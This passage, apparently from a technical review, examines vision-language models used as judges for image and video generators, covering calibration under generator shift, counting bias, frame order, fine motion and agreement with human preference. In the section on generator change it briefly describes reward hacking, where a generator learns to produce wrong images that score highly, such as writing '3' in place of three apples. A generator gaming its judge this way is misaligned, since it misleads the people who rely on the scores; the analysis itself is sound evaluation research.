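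It is less clear that the clusters are responsible. Slyman and colleagues got an ECE of 0.090 with 4 clusters and 0.091 with 64, although 20 labelled pairs provide very little information about 64 kinds of image. The published formulas suggest another cause. In BPE's formula, the term that favours even weights counts once, while in MMB's it counts once for every labelled pair. MMB's weights therefore depend on the average log-probability within a cluster instead of the total. In the example with −0.5 and −0.7, the better wording would get 55% of the weight instead of 98%. MMB may do better largely because it keeps more of the averaging across wordings. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a temperature or Platt correction fitted to the best single wording on the same 20 pairs.

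On the pairs without a true preference, the plain average came closest to 0.5. These pairs come from MJBench, a benchmark for demographic bias, and show different people for the same caption. Slyman and colleagues assume an unbiased judge would have no preference between them, but the images may differ in quality, which could justify some confidence above 0.5. The researchers fitted the weights for this test on original images paired with copies they had damaged by blur, noise or extreme contrast. The right answer in these pairs is obvious, so fitting on them probably favours wordings that make the judge confident. This could explain why the weighted methods did worse than the plain average.

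### When the generator changes

A fitted correction records how often one set of outputs was right at each score. Training changes the outputs. Bayes' rule separates two ways in which this can spoil the correction. For a judge's score $s$,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \ln\frac{P(s\mid \text{right})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

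Suppose the generator improves from 60% correct apple pictures to 90%, and the judge treats right and wrong pictures as it did before. Only the last term changes, from 0.41 to 2.20. Every corrected logit should then go up by 1.79, so a score that was corrected to 0.80 should now be corrected to 0.96. In Platt scaling, only $b$ changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that assuming a verdict always implies the same chance of being right gives wrong results when the share of right answers changes.

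The first term on the right can change too. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this "transport failure", where the prompts stay the same but a changed model produces different kinds of responses, which trigger the judge's biases. Reward hacking can cause this by producing wrong pictures with high scores, such as a picture with "3" written in it instead of three apples. The old correction then overstates the chance that a high-scoring picture is right, and no shift based on the generator's overall success rate fully fixes this.

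*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes checking the correction by labeling a sample of outputs from the changed model and averaging the difference between each outcome and its corrected probability. If the corrected probabilities average 0.80 and only 55% of the pictures are right, the average difference is −0.25 and the correction needs refitting. An average of zero doesn't prove that the correction still works, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

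Guaranteeing calibration on new data requires labels from that data. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no method can do it with only old labels and new unlabelled scores. For example, if a judge's scores look the same in two situations, but the judge is right half the time in one and always in the other, any single probability assigned to those scores is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

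Afrin and Shihab also measured how corrections transfer between eight kinds of text task, such as maths, coding and summarizing, with 13 language models as judges. A Platt correction fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. A temperature fitted on just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. The two corrections differ in both method and source of labels, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Afrin and Shihab repeated the test with answers from a second generator, but did not test whether a correction fitted on one generator's answers works on the other's.

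Hayes and colleagues come closer to testing a change of generator, by applying their trained correctness model to answers from four unseen open language models. It still ranked answers well (AUC 0.810), but its probabilities were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.259). Refitting on 100 labelled answers per model lowered the ECE to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression. Skipping this refitting is riskiest when comparing models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that reusing one set of calibration labels across several models can distort each model's estimated accuracy, and distorts the differences between models even more.

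None of these studies follows a correction through the training of an image or video generator, where each update shifts the outputs toward whatever the judge rewards. Labels collected at the start of a run would be least informative about the outputs that matter most by the end, which are those the generator has learned to produce because they score highly.

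## Controlled tests on object counts, action order and fine motion

Labels on a generator's outputs show how often a judge is right, but not what its verdicts depend on. A picture with four apples instead of three may also have bad lighting, and a low score could come from either fault. A controlled test compares two images or videos that differ in only one property, so any difference in score must come from that property. The researchers also know the correct answer from how they made the pair, so people only have to confirm that they can see the difference.

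Li, He and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 pairs of videos this way for *IsoVRBench*, 1,000 for each of eight changes. They wanted each change to be noticeable to people, to leave everything else the same, and to produce a video that a generator could plausibly have made. Some changes isolate a single difference much better than others. Shuffling a video's frames leaves every frame intact, whereas rendering the prompt again with a weaker generator can alter texture, motion and content at once.

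The judges did far better on the less controlled pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each rated eight frames per video, and their score was the expected rating over ten digits. GPT-4.1 scored the original above a weaker generator's video in 85.5% of pairs, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 82.6%. When the videos differed only in frame order, the figures were 58.9% and 57.1%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. People picked the original in all 45 shuffled pairs they saw.

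### Asking "Are there four?" or "How many?"

The judge in the running example gave the four-apple picture a yes-probability of 0.90 for "Does the image show three apples?" It might give 0.95 for "Does the image show four apples?" The two answers cannot both be right, but a yes/no readout scores each question separately, so they need not agree. Vision-language models also tend to answer "yes", which is why *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left yes/no questions out of its counting test.

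The alternative is to ask "How many apples are there?" and read the probabilities of the number words. Suppose the judge gives these, after adding up spellings such as "three" and "3" and renormalizing:

| Answer | two | three | four | five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The score for "three red apples" is now 0.38. Because the probabilities add up to 1, evidence for four apples counts against three.

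The distribution also indicates how large the error is. The expected distance from the requested count is 0.02 × 1 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.67 apples. If the judge were certain of its count, the expected distance would be 1 for a picture with four apples and 6 for one with nine. Liu and colleagues' detector-based reward also makes this distinction. Measuring the distance from the average count doesn't work, because a judge that assigns equal probability to two and four, and none to other counts, has an average of exactly three, the requested count.

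The gradient changes too. For a requested count $c$ and logits $z_k$ for the number words,

$$\nabla_x \ln P(c) = \sum_{k \neq c} P(k)\,\big(\nabla_x z_c - \nabla_x z_k\big).$$

The weights add up to $1-P(c)$, so this readout saturates just as a yes/no answer does. But its gradient compares the requested count with each rival separately. In the example, 0.55 of the total weight of 0.62 goes to the contrast between "three" and "four", which is the mistake in the picture. A yes/no question has only the contrast between "Yes" and "No", where "No" covers every wrong count. This argument rests only on the formula, and the gradient could still target the wrong pixels if the judge does not reliably detect the fourth apple.

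In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges count by keeping the picture fixed and changing the text. A model passes an item if it scores the correct text above an incorrect one, so differences in picture quality cannot help it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score was the probability of "Yes" to "Is this a good image of: …?" The table shows accuracy on two sets of counting items, where guessing gives 50%.

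| Model | CV-Bench counting items | CountBench |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| ImageReward | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| HPSv2 | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| CLIP | 57.8% | 82.6% |
| HPSv3 | 62.7% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.5% | 85.9% |

HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on human preferences between images. That training lowered its score by 7.8 points on the first set and raised it by about one point on the second, and it also weakened other visual skills. CountBench, which covers counts up to ten, may not require much exact counting. CLIP cannot answer questions, yet it comes within about three points of Qwen2.5-VL-7B there. If the picture shows three objects and the wrong text has "nine", a rough impression of quantity is enough to reject the text. Off-by-one errors are harder to detect, and generators make them often.

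Both sets test only ranking, so a model that does well on them can still be badly calibrated, as judge B was on the ten apple pictures.

### Expectation in place of looking

A judge can also arrive at a count without counting, from what is typical. Suppose a generated picture shows a dog with five legs. Bayes' rule in odds form combines the evidence in the picture with what the model expected beforehand:

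$$\frac{P(\text{five}\mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{four}\mid \text{picture})} = \frac{P(\text{picture}\mid \text{five})}{P(\text{picture}\mid \text{four})} \times \frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})}.$$

If the evidence in a picture of a dog favours five legs by 20 to 1, but the model's prior favours four legs by 99 to 1, the combined odds are 99 to 20 for four legs, a probability of 0.83. This is sensible for photographs, where an apparent fifth leg is usually a tail or part of another dog. But if a generator draws a fifth leg on one dog in five, the correct prior odds for four legs are only 4 to 1, and the same evidence gives five legs a probability of 0.83. A judge that is well calibrated on photographs can therefore be confidently wrong about generated pictures.

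CounterCount tests this with 554 pairs of generated pictures. One picture in each pair shows the usual number of some part, such as a cat with one tail, and the other is an edited copy with a different number. Alzahrani and colleagues asked 16 models to choose the right number from four options. The models' mean accuracy was 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their answers on edited pictures and some other wrong number in 11.4%, so about 77% of their errors match the answer a model would give without counting. Even Claude Sonnet 5, which had the highest accuracy on the usual pictures at 96.9%, scored 47.5% on the edited ones.

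Models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when it added one. A judge with this bias would overlook a missing finger more often than an extra one.

Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for the source of the expectation. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must recognize the subject in the picture. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images are altered and that they should count only what they see. Letting four of the models reason in writing first added 3.8 points. These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

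*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same problem in five earlier models. When counting the legs of birds and mammals shown with one extra leg, they were right only 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the usual number. Most of the models tested in CounterCount are newer and do much better, but the two studies used different pictures, so the difference in scores doesn't directly measure progress.

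The wording of a question can also create an expectation, since a judge asked about "three red apples" has already read the number three. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, tried to separate the effect of the wording from that of the picture. They took 540 pictures with their original questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each, one of them from the picture alone. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0% on those written from the picture alone, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. Singla and colleagues take such drops as a sign that models rely on the text. But the new questions are also harder. An AI rater put their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, against 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the generated answers.

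Their test with the picture withheld is more direct and favours the models. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the picture but only 5% to 9% without it. Most of the models' correct answers therefore depended on the picture. Guessing without the picture rarely works on these questions, but a judge answering yes/no questions can be right half the time that way.

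The same check would take little compute to run on a judge. Suppose "Does the image show three apples?" gets a yes-probability of 0.80 with a blank picture and 0.90 with the real one. The logit differences between "yes" and "no" are 1.39 and 2.20, so the real picture added only 0.81 to the 1.39 already present with the blank one.

### Frames in the wrong order

A judge that recognizes a raw egg, a pan and a fried egg can likewise assume the usual order of events without checking it. *Order Matters* (Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short sequences of pictures showing the steps of a recipe. Some sequences were altered by swapping two steps, others by replacing one to three pictures with ones that didn't belong. The judge compared each altered sequence with the correct one and chose the better.

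Ianaro and colleagues fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a model with about 7 billion parameters, to act as the judges. The judges chose correctly in 75% to 82% of comparisons when pictures were out of place, but in only 59% to 62% when steps were out of order. Every picture in a reordered sequence belongs to the recipe, so checking the pictures one by one doesn't reveal the error.

When comparing two sequences, the judges favoured whichever came first, by up to 15%. Suppose a judge has a true preference of 0.5 logits for the correct sequence and a bias of 0.8 logits towards whichever comes first. If the correct sequence comes first, the total is 1.3 and the judge prefers it with a probability of 0.79. If it comes second, the total is −0.3 and the probability falls to 0.43. Averaging the two logits gives 0.5, or a probability of 0.62, which removes the bias only if it is the same size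 in both orders.

Rating each sequence separately avoids this bias, but it hid the failure in tests by Ianaro and colleagues, where judges tended to give ordered and shuffled sequences similarly high ratings. This is a concern for training, where a judge usually scores one video at a time.

They trace the weakness to the architecture. In these models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the usual way of encoding positions weakens links between distant tokens, which could make the middle of a sequence hard to use. Two larger and newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, had the same problems when tested without fine-tuning.

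But Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, got large gains from training alone. They generated several clips of about three seconds from the same starting picture, each with a different action, and joined them in a known order. Because the scene stays the same, models can tell the order only from the actions. The models had to list the actions in sequence or say whether a proposed order was correct.

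| Model | Order list, before | Order list, after | Yes/no, before | Yes/no, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.5% | 43.8% | 57.8% | 72.7% |
| InternVL3-9B | 13.2% | 61.3% | 53.0% | 84.7% |

On the yes/no items, which most resemble a judge's checks, both models initially scored close to chance. The training used two kinds of pairs. The first kind pairs a correct answer with a wrong one for the same video, and the model learns to prefer the correct answer. The second kind pairs the right video with a version that has the same clips in a different order, and the model learns to give the same answer a higher probability with the right video. With the first kind alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 37.1% and 67.4%. Fine-tuning on ordinary captions did not help (14.9% and 55.9%).

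The architecture therefore does not prevent learning action order, at least for a few short clips that cut from one action to the next. Some of the gain may be specific to the test, because the training and test videos came from the same image and video models. The labels are also imperfect. People who reviewed a sample of the order-list items marked the label correct in 81.1% of their judgments and ambiguous in another 11.9%.

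Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenVideoLens*, changed the frame order while asking about specific faults in generated videos, such as broken movement. They report F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares, the reported faults that are real and the real faults that the model reports. These are the results with eight frames:

| Fault and model | Ordered | Random | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
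| Inter-frame consistency, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Inter-frame consistency, InternVL3.5-8B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Faces and movement, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Faces and movement, InternVL3.5-8B | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Physical interaction, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Physical interaction, InternVL3.5-8B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of time. The scores are so low that they had little room to fall, which weakens the inference. But shuffling breaks the movement in every video, so a model that followed the order should have reported many more faults, which would probably have raised the scores. F1 can also stay the same while individual answers change, so counting the changed answers would have been more informative.

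In the same test, Zou and colleagues put five, ten or fifteen questions about a video into one prompt, and both models gave the same answer to all of them for more than 90% of the videos. Question decomposition methods, which split a prompt into separate checks, should therefore ask each question separately.

If a judge's score does not depend on frame order, training on it cannot teach order. A video of someone opening a door and the same video in reverse get equal scores, so they also get equal advantages in group-relative training. Backpropagating through the judge does not help either, because the gradient for each frame depends on what that frame and the others show, not on where the frame comes in the video. The gradient therefore cannot push the video toward showing the closed door first.

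### Evidence that falls between frames

A judge usually receives a handful of frames and not the whole video, and the evidence for an action can be missing from them. In Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *CodingVBench*, the judge gets $n$ frames out of $T$, at positions

$$\text{round}\left(\frac{i\,(T-1)}{n-1}\right), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1.$$

The code-rendered videos have 120 frames and last five seconds. With eight frames, the judge gets every seventeenth one, about 0.7 seconds apart. If a bat touches a ball for five frames, the chance that one of the eight shows the contact is about 5 in 17, or 29%. With four frames, the chance is about 13%. The judge may infer the hit from the ball's later path, but it may also infer a hit that never happened. To tell the order of two events, the judge needs at least one frame from each. If someone claps and then waves between two sampled frames,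 no judge could tell which came first.

Judges still miss some faults when they see more frames. Li and colleagues cut each video into six segments and rearranged them so that none stayed in place. If the segments are equally long, eight evenly spaced frames include at least one from each, so they contain evidence of the new order. More frames, up to 48, did not help GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL-8B use that evidence. Between four frames and their best frame counts, the two models lost 6.6 and 6.1 points on shuffled videos, although they gained 18.9 and 16.2 points at spotting videos in which a few frames are held so that the motion stutters. VideoReward, which is trained on human preferences between videos, improved by 16.9 points on shuffled videos, but only to 66.1%. Zou and colleagues gave two models maps of the motion between neighbouring frames, but the models' accuracy at spotting physically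 impossible events was only 0.51 and 0.49.

CodingVBench reports more encouraging results from newer models. Its videos come from programs written by AI coding agents, so researchers can change one behaviour, such as making an arrow miss its target, and render the scene again with everything else the same. Zhu and colleagues made ten pairs of original and edited videos for each of six kinds of edit. Five kinds break the request, and the sixth only shifts the colours, so the video still meets it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge got both verdicts right. For the first five kinds, it had to accept the original and reject the edited video, and for the colour shift it had to accept both.

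| Edit | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1 frame | 4 frames | 8 frames | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 8 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor frozen | 20 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Contact missed | 40 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Camera moves over a frozen action | 20 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Left and right swapped | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Time reversed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Colours shifted | 60 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

The number of frames a judge needs depends on the property it is checking. One frame is enough to tell left from right, and four are enough to tell a reversed video from the original. Detection of missed contact, which can depend on a fraction of a second, improves only with eight. But overall agreement with people changes little as frames are added. On 359 videos with human labels, GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with people 91.1% of the time with one frame, 92.5% with four and 92.7% with eight. Most of the videos met their request, so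 accepting all of them would give 88.6% agreement.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on reversed videos, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.9% on shuffled ones. Part of the difference is surely due to the newer model, but Zhu and colleagues also made the task easier. They gave the judge a timestamp for each frame and told it to look for frozen actors, missed contact, swapped sides and reversed camera movement, which are nearly the same faults that the edits introduced. The test therefore measures whether a judge can find a fault it has been warned about. The figures are also rough, because there were only ten pairs per edit. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 72% upwards, and seven out of ten with a rate between about 40% and 89%.

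Frame sampling also affects the judge gradient. The score's derivative with respect to any frame the judge doesn't receive is exactly zero. If the judge receives eight frames of a 49-frame clip, the other 41 can change only because they share the generator's weights and latents with those eight.

### Right order, wrong verdict

GPT-6.1 Sol scored the original above the edited video in all 50 pairs where the edit broke the request, but it got both verdicts right in seven of the ten pairs with missed contact. In the other three, both scores fell on the same side of the acceptance threshold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked 46 of the 50 pairs correctly and got both verdicts right in four of the ten pairs with missed contact.

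Most of the tests described here report accuracy or agreement with people, so they do not show whether a score of 0.9 on a contact question is correct as often as a score of 0.9 on a left-right question. CodingVBench's verdicts come closest to measuring this. The same cut-off worked in every pair for swapped sides but failed in three out of ten for missed contact, which suggests that equal scores mean different things for the two properties. Even a separate correction for each type of question might not be enough, because a judge can rank each original above its own edited copy without any single cut-off separating all the originals from all the copies.

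GPT-6.1 Sol scored a video of a sword fight 48 and a copy with shifted colours 52, and rejected both because it detected no contact between the blades. People had confirmed that the original met the request. The contact may have fallen between the sampled frames, in which case a low score was reasonable given what the judge was shown. Zhu and colleagues did not test this separately. If this explanation is right, recalibration can make the judge suitably unsure about contact, but only more frames can show whether the blades touched.

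### Body parts and fine motion

Fine motion, such as which arm moves and when, is even harder to judge than contact, which is at least visible as an event. *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied fine motion with rendered human figures that have no background, clothing or lighting to distract a judge.

They first tested how well twelve vision-language models understand such movement, using 1,307 expert-checked items on body parts, direction of movement and type of action. The models answered multiple-choice questions, wrote captions and corrected captions containing errors. On the multiple-choice questions, direction was the hardest category for most models. The closed models averaged 73.8 out of 100 on body parts and 50.7 on direction, while the open models averaged 48.8 on body parts and 42.5 on direction. Models were better at finding caption errors than at fixing them. Gemini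 3.1 Flash found 76.8% of the wrong phrases but corrected 44.9%, and the average gap across the twelve models was 26 points.

Cao and colleagues then used Gemini 3.1 Flash to judge generated motion and compared its judgments with those of human raters. The prompts had three levels of difficulty: a single action, several actions in a row, and specific movements of individual body parts at particular times. For each prompt, three generators each produced a motion, and people picked the best. The table gives agreement on single clips (instance-level) and on how the generators compare overall (system-level).

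| Measure | Single action | Several actions | Body-part detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-level correlation (Pearson) | 0.774 | 0.495 | 0.116 |
| Instance-level rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.737 | 0.485 | 0.071 |
| Same choice as people | 80% | 56% | 40% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) | 0.701 | 0.346 | 0.104 |
| System-level correlation (Pearson) | 0.966 | 1.000 | −0.146 |
| Clips | 20 | 50 | 20 |

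With three motions to choose from, random guessing would agree with people a third of the time, so 40% on body-part detail is barely better than chance. On single clips, the drop in correlation from single actions to body-part detail is too large for the small samples to explain. If each clip counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.91 for single actions and from about −0.35 to 0.53 for body-part detail.

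The system-level figures are much weaker evidence, because each correlation is calculated from only three generators and is therefore extremely unstable. If the judge's scores were unrelated to people's, and both were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.966 or higher would occur about one time in twelve, and one of −0.146 or lower would occur 45% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe the judge as anti-correlated with people on body-part detail, but the data are just as compatible with no relation, or with a fairly strong positive one. The correlation of 1.000 for several actions is stronger evidence, though it also comes from three generators.

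It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from fine motion itself, because each level used a different set of three generators as well as different prompts. If the generators at the third level produced motions of similar quality, people's choices would be closer to arbitrary and any judge would agree with them less. A controlled test would edit the movement of one arm in an otherwise identical clip, as CodingVBench does with contact.

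People may disagree more about body parts. Before building their own question set, Cao and colleagues had three motion experts answer 150 questions from an older one. The experts matched the official answer on 65.3% of questions about actions, 57.1% about direction and 37.0% about body parts, where both "hand" and "arm" were often defensible. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 69.2% of the items, and matched the official answer on 65.5% of those.

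Trouble recognizing body parts doesn't fully explain the judge's failure either. The closed models, which include Gemini 3.1 Flash, did better on average on multiple-choice questions about body parts than on those about direction. At the third level, the judge also has to follow several parts at once and check when each one moves. Cao and colleagues suggest that this combination causes the failure. The clips came from a single fixed camera at the front, so some of the movement the judge had to check, such as an arm behind the back, may not have been visible.

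## Agreement with human preference

In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer because they created the fault. The question of which of two pictures looks better has no such answer, so the standard is what people prefer, and people often disagree.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy. People choose between two pictures made from the same prompt, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the chosen picture higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

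Rank correlations compare longer rankings. Kendall's tau counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, $C$, and in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Suppose people rank four apple pictures 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's tau is 0.67. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$, here 0.83. Spearman's correlation uses the differences in rank and gives 0.80. All three depend only on order, so they don't measure calibration.

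On yes/no questions, raw agreement can be high simply because one answer is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. If 72% of the correct answers are "Yes", a judge that always answers "Yes" agrees 72% of the time but has a kappa of 0. On 5,924 checklist decisions in *MDMR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Its kappa was 0.642, which implies chance agreement of about 59%.

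Ties can change the result just as much. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared the same 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose a winner rather than a tie, they agreed 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.49.

### How much people agree with each other

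Suppose again that 60% of people prefer the four-apple picture to a duller one with exactly three apples. A judge that always chooses the four-apple picture agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, the highest rate possible for this pair. Two randomly chosen people agree only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it detects nothing that they miss.

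In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), three people rated each generated image. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the human ratings, compared with 0.68 for one annotator against the mean of the other two. For visual defects such as garbled text and extra limbs, the judge's correlation was lower than the annotators' (0.59 compared with 0.64), and the judge was too lenient.

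Scorers agree with human preference much less on graphic design. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) recruited two groups of five professional designers to rank posters, logos and other designs from four generators. Of the nine scorers tested against each group's majority vote, the best reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.543. The paper compares this with 0.741 for a single designer, but that figure is the share of the five designers who voted with the majority, and the majority includes each designer's own vote. With this formula, five people voting at random would average 0.69.

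Their vote counts allow a fairer comparison. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. If one compares each designer with the other four and counts a tie as half, the accuracy is

$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

The best scorer is therefore about 6 points below a typical designer, not 20. Zhu and colleagues trained a small network on the designers' rankings, and it reached 0.611.

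Part of the judges' shortfall comes from position bias. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its choice of image in 68% of pairs when the two images swapped places, and each of these pairs counted as half right. Its overall accuracy was 0.539, so it must have been right on about 62% of the other pairs.

Judges also report differences where people see none. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and judges chose which of two images gave stronger evidence of a value, or answered that they were about the same. Most people answered "about the same" for 30 of 60 pairs, while most judges gave that answer for only 5. In the 30 pairs where most people chose an image, most judges chose the same one 22 times. An answer of "about the same" corresponds to a preference probability near 0.5, so the judges were overconfident.

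The judges were also overconfident in the same way. They agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, compared with 54% for the annotators. Adding a second judge may therefore provide less protection than it seems to. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares a generator trained with reinforcement learning against the original generator, using a vision-language model to pick the best of 16 images from the original. Three other vision-language judges, one of them from a different model family, accepted a far larger share of the wrong images among the picks than among the trained generator's outputs. The gap between the two methods was therefore smaller when measured by any of the three judges than when measured by people.

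Random disagreement with human preference does less damage than errors that always favour the same kind of picture, because random errors average out. When *Pref-GRPO* flipped 10% of the preference outcomes at random during training, the results got only slightly worse.

### Current judges on hard pairs

On some tasks, judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's scores for 168 images had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 between human raters.

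Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, selected harder cases by first removing pairs on which nine judges almost all agreed. Three people then compared each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped pairs with unclear or conflicting ratings. They kept about half, and annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the text-to-image pairs among them. The accuracies below are for these 1,000 pairs, which exclude both the easy and the contested cases.

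| Scorer | Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Written verdict | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | Written verdict | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Written verdict | 64.1% |
| HPSv3 | Preference score | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes-probability (VQAScore) | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Written verdict | 50.4% |

The last three rows use the same underlying model, since HPSv3 is Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on more than a million human preferences. Reading the yes-probability instead of a written verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 points without training. HPSv3 scored only 1.9 points higher than that, which could be due to chance with 1,000 pairs. Larger and newer judges did better than both, and models released since then may do better still.

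Hu and colleagues had seven judges each pick the best of eight outputs. Judges with higher accuracy on the benchmark tended to pick better outputs, with correlations above 0.8. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised the score of the image generator FLUX on GenAI-Bench from 73% to 79%.

Judges are less accurate when comparing two outputs of the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 79.7% of pairs from different generators and 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. The second figure is more relevant to group-relative training, where every picture in a group comes from one generator.

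Matching human ratings probably gets harder as the generator improves. In Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues' data, the judge's correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for images from SDXL, an older generator, but 0.39 for those from the much stronger GPT-Image-1. People rated nearly all of GPT-Image-1's images highly, which left little difference to rank, and they also agreed less with each other.

### The Bradley-Terry model

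To train a scorer on human choices, researchers need a rule that connects scores to preferences. Most use the Bradley-Terry model. If a scorer gives picture $x$ the score $r(x,c)$ for prompt $c$, the probability that people prefer $x_1$ to $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c)\big).$$

A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. For the pair where 60% of people prefer the four-apple picture, the correct difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Training minimizes the log loss, $-\ln \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the picture people chose and $r_l$ is the score of the other.

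The model's preference probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of them. The scores therefore have no natural threshold for "meets the prompt". The probabilities can still be calibrated, and one can check them against the share of people who chose each picture.

The model also assumes that all pictures lie on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *TASTE*, such cycles occurred in 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with 21% for random votes. One scale therefore describes the designers' tastes fairly well, though with a lot of noise.

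A harder problem is that a single choice can reflect both beauty and correctness. If people choose a picture that is prettier and more accurate, the scorer can lower its loss by learning only what makes pictures pretty.

### The cost of preference training

Su and colleagues at Stanford measured how much this mixing hurts performance. They tested preferences on ImageRewardDB, a set of human rankings of generated images. They tested visual reasoning with the reversed test behind the counting results described earlier, which keeps the image fixed and checks whether a model scores the correct text above an incorrect one. Guessing gives 50% on Winoground in this form, which is easier than the version that requires matching two images with two captions.

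| Model | ImageRewardDB | Winoground | WhatsUp (positions) | Average of eight visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 89.4% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-2B, untuned | 55.3% | 75.9% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, trained on preferences | 66.3% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-2B, trained with CrossPairs | 66.3% | 71.6% | 92.2% | 85.3% |

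HPSv3 scored 10.2 points higher than its base model on human preferences but 16.5 points lower on Winoground. Su and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they trained the smaller Qwen3-2B themselves, and a third model, SmolVLM2, also showed it. The last row shows their remedy.

They first tried lighter training than the standard run, which updated the last nine layers of the language model. The lighter versions either updated only four layers or used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. These versions kept slightly more visual reasoning ability, though still far less than the untuned model, and predicted preferences less well.

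They then tried merging the weights of the untuned and trained models:

$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\phi_{\text{tuned}}$$

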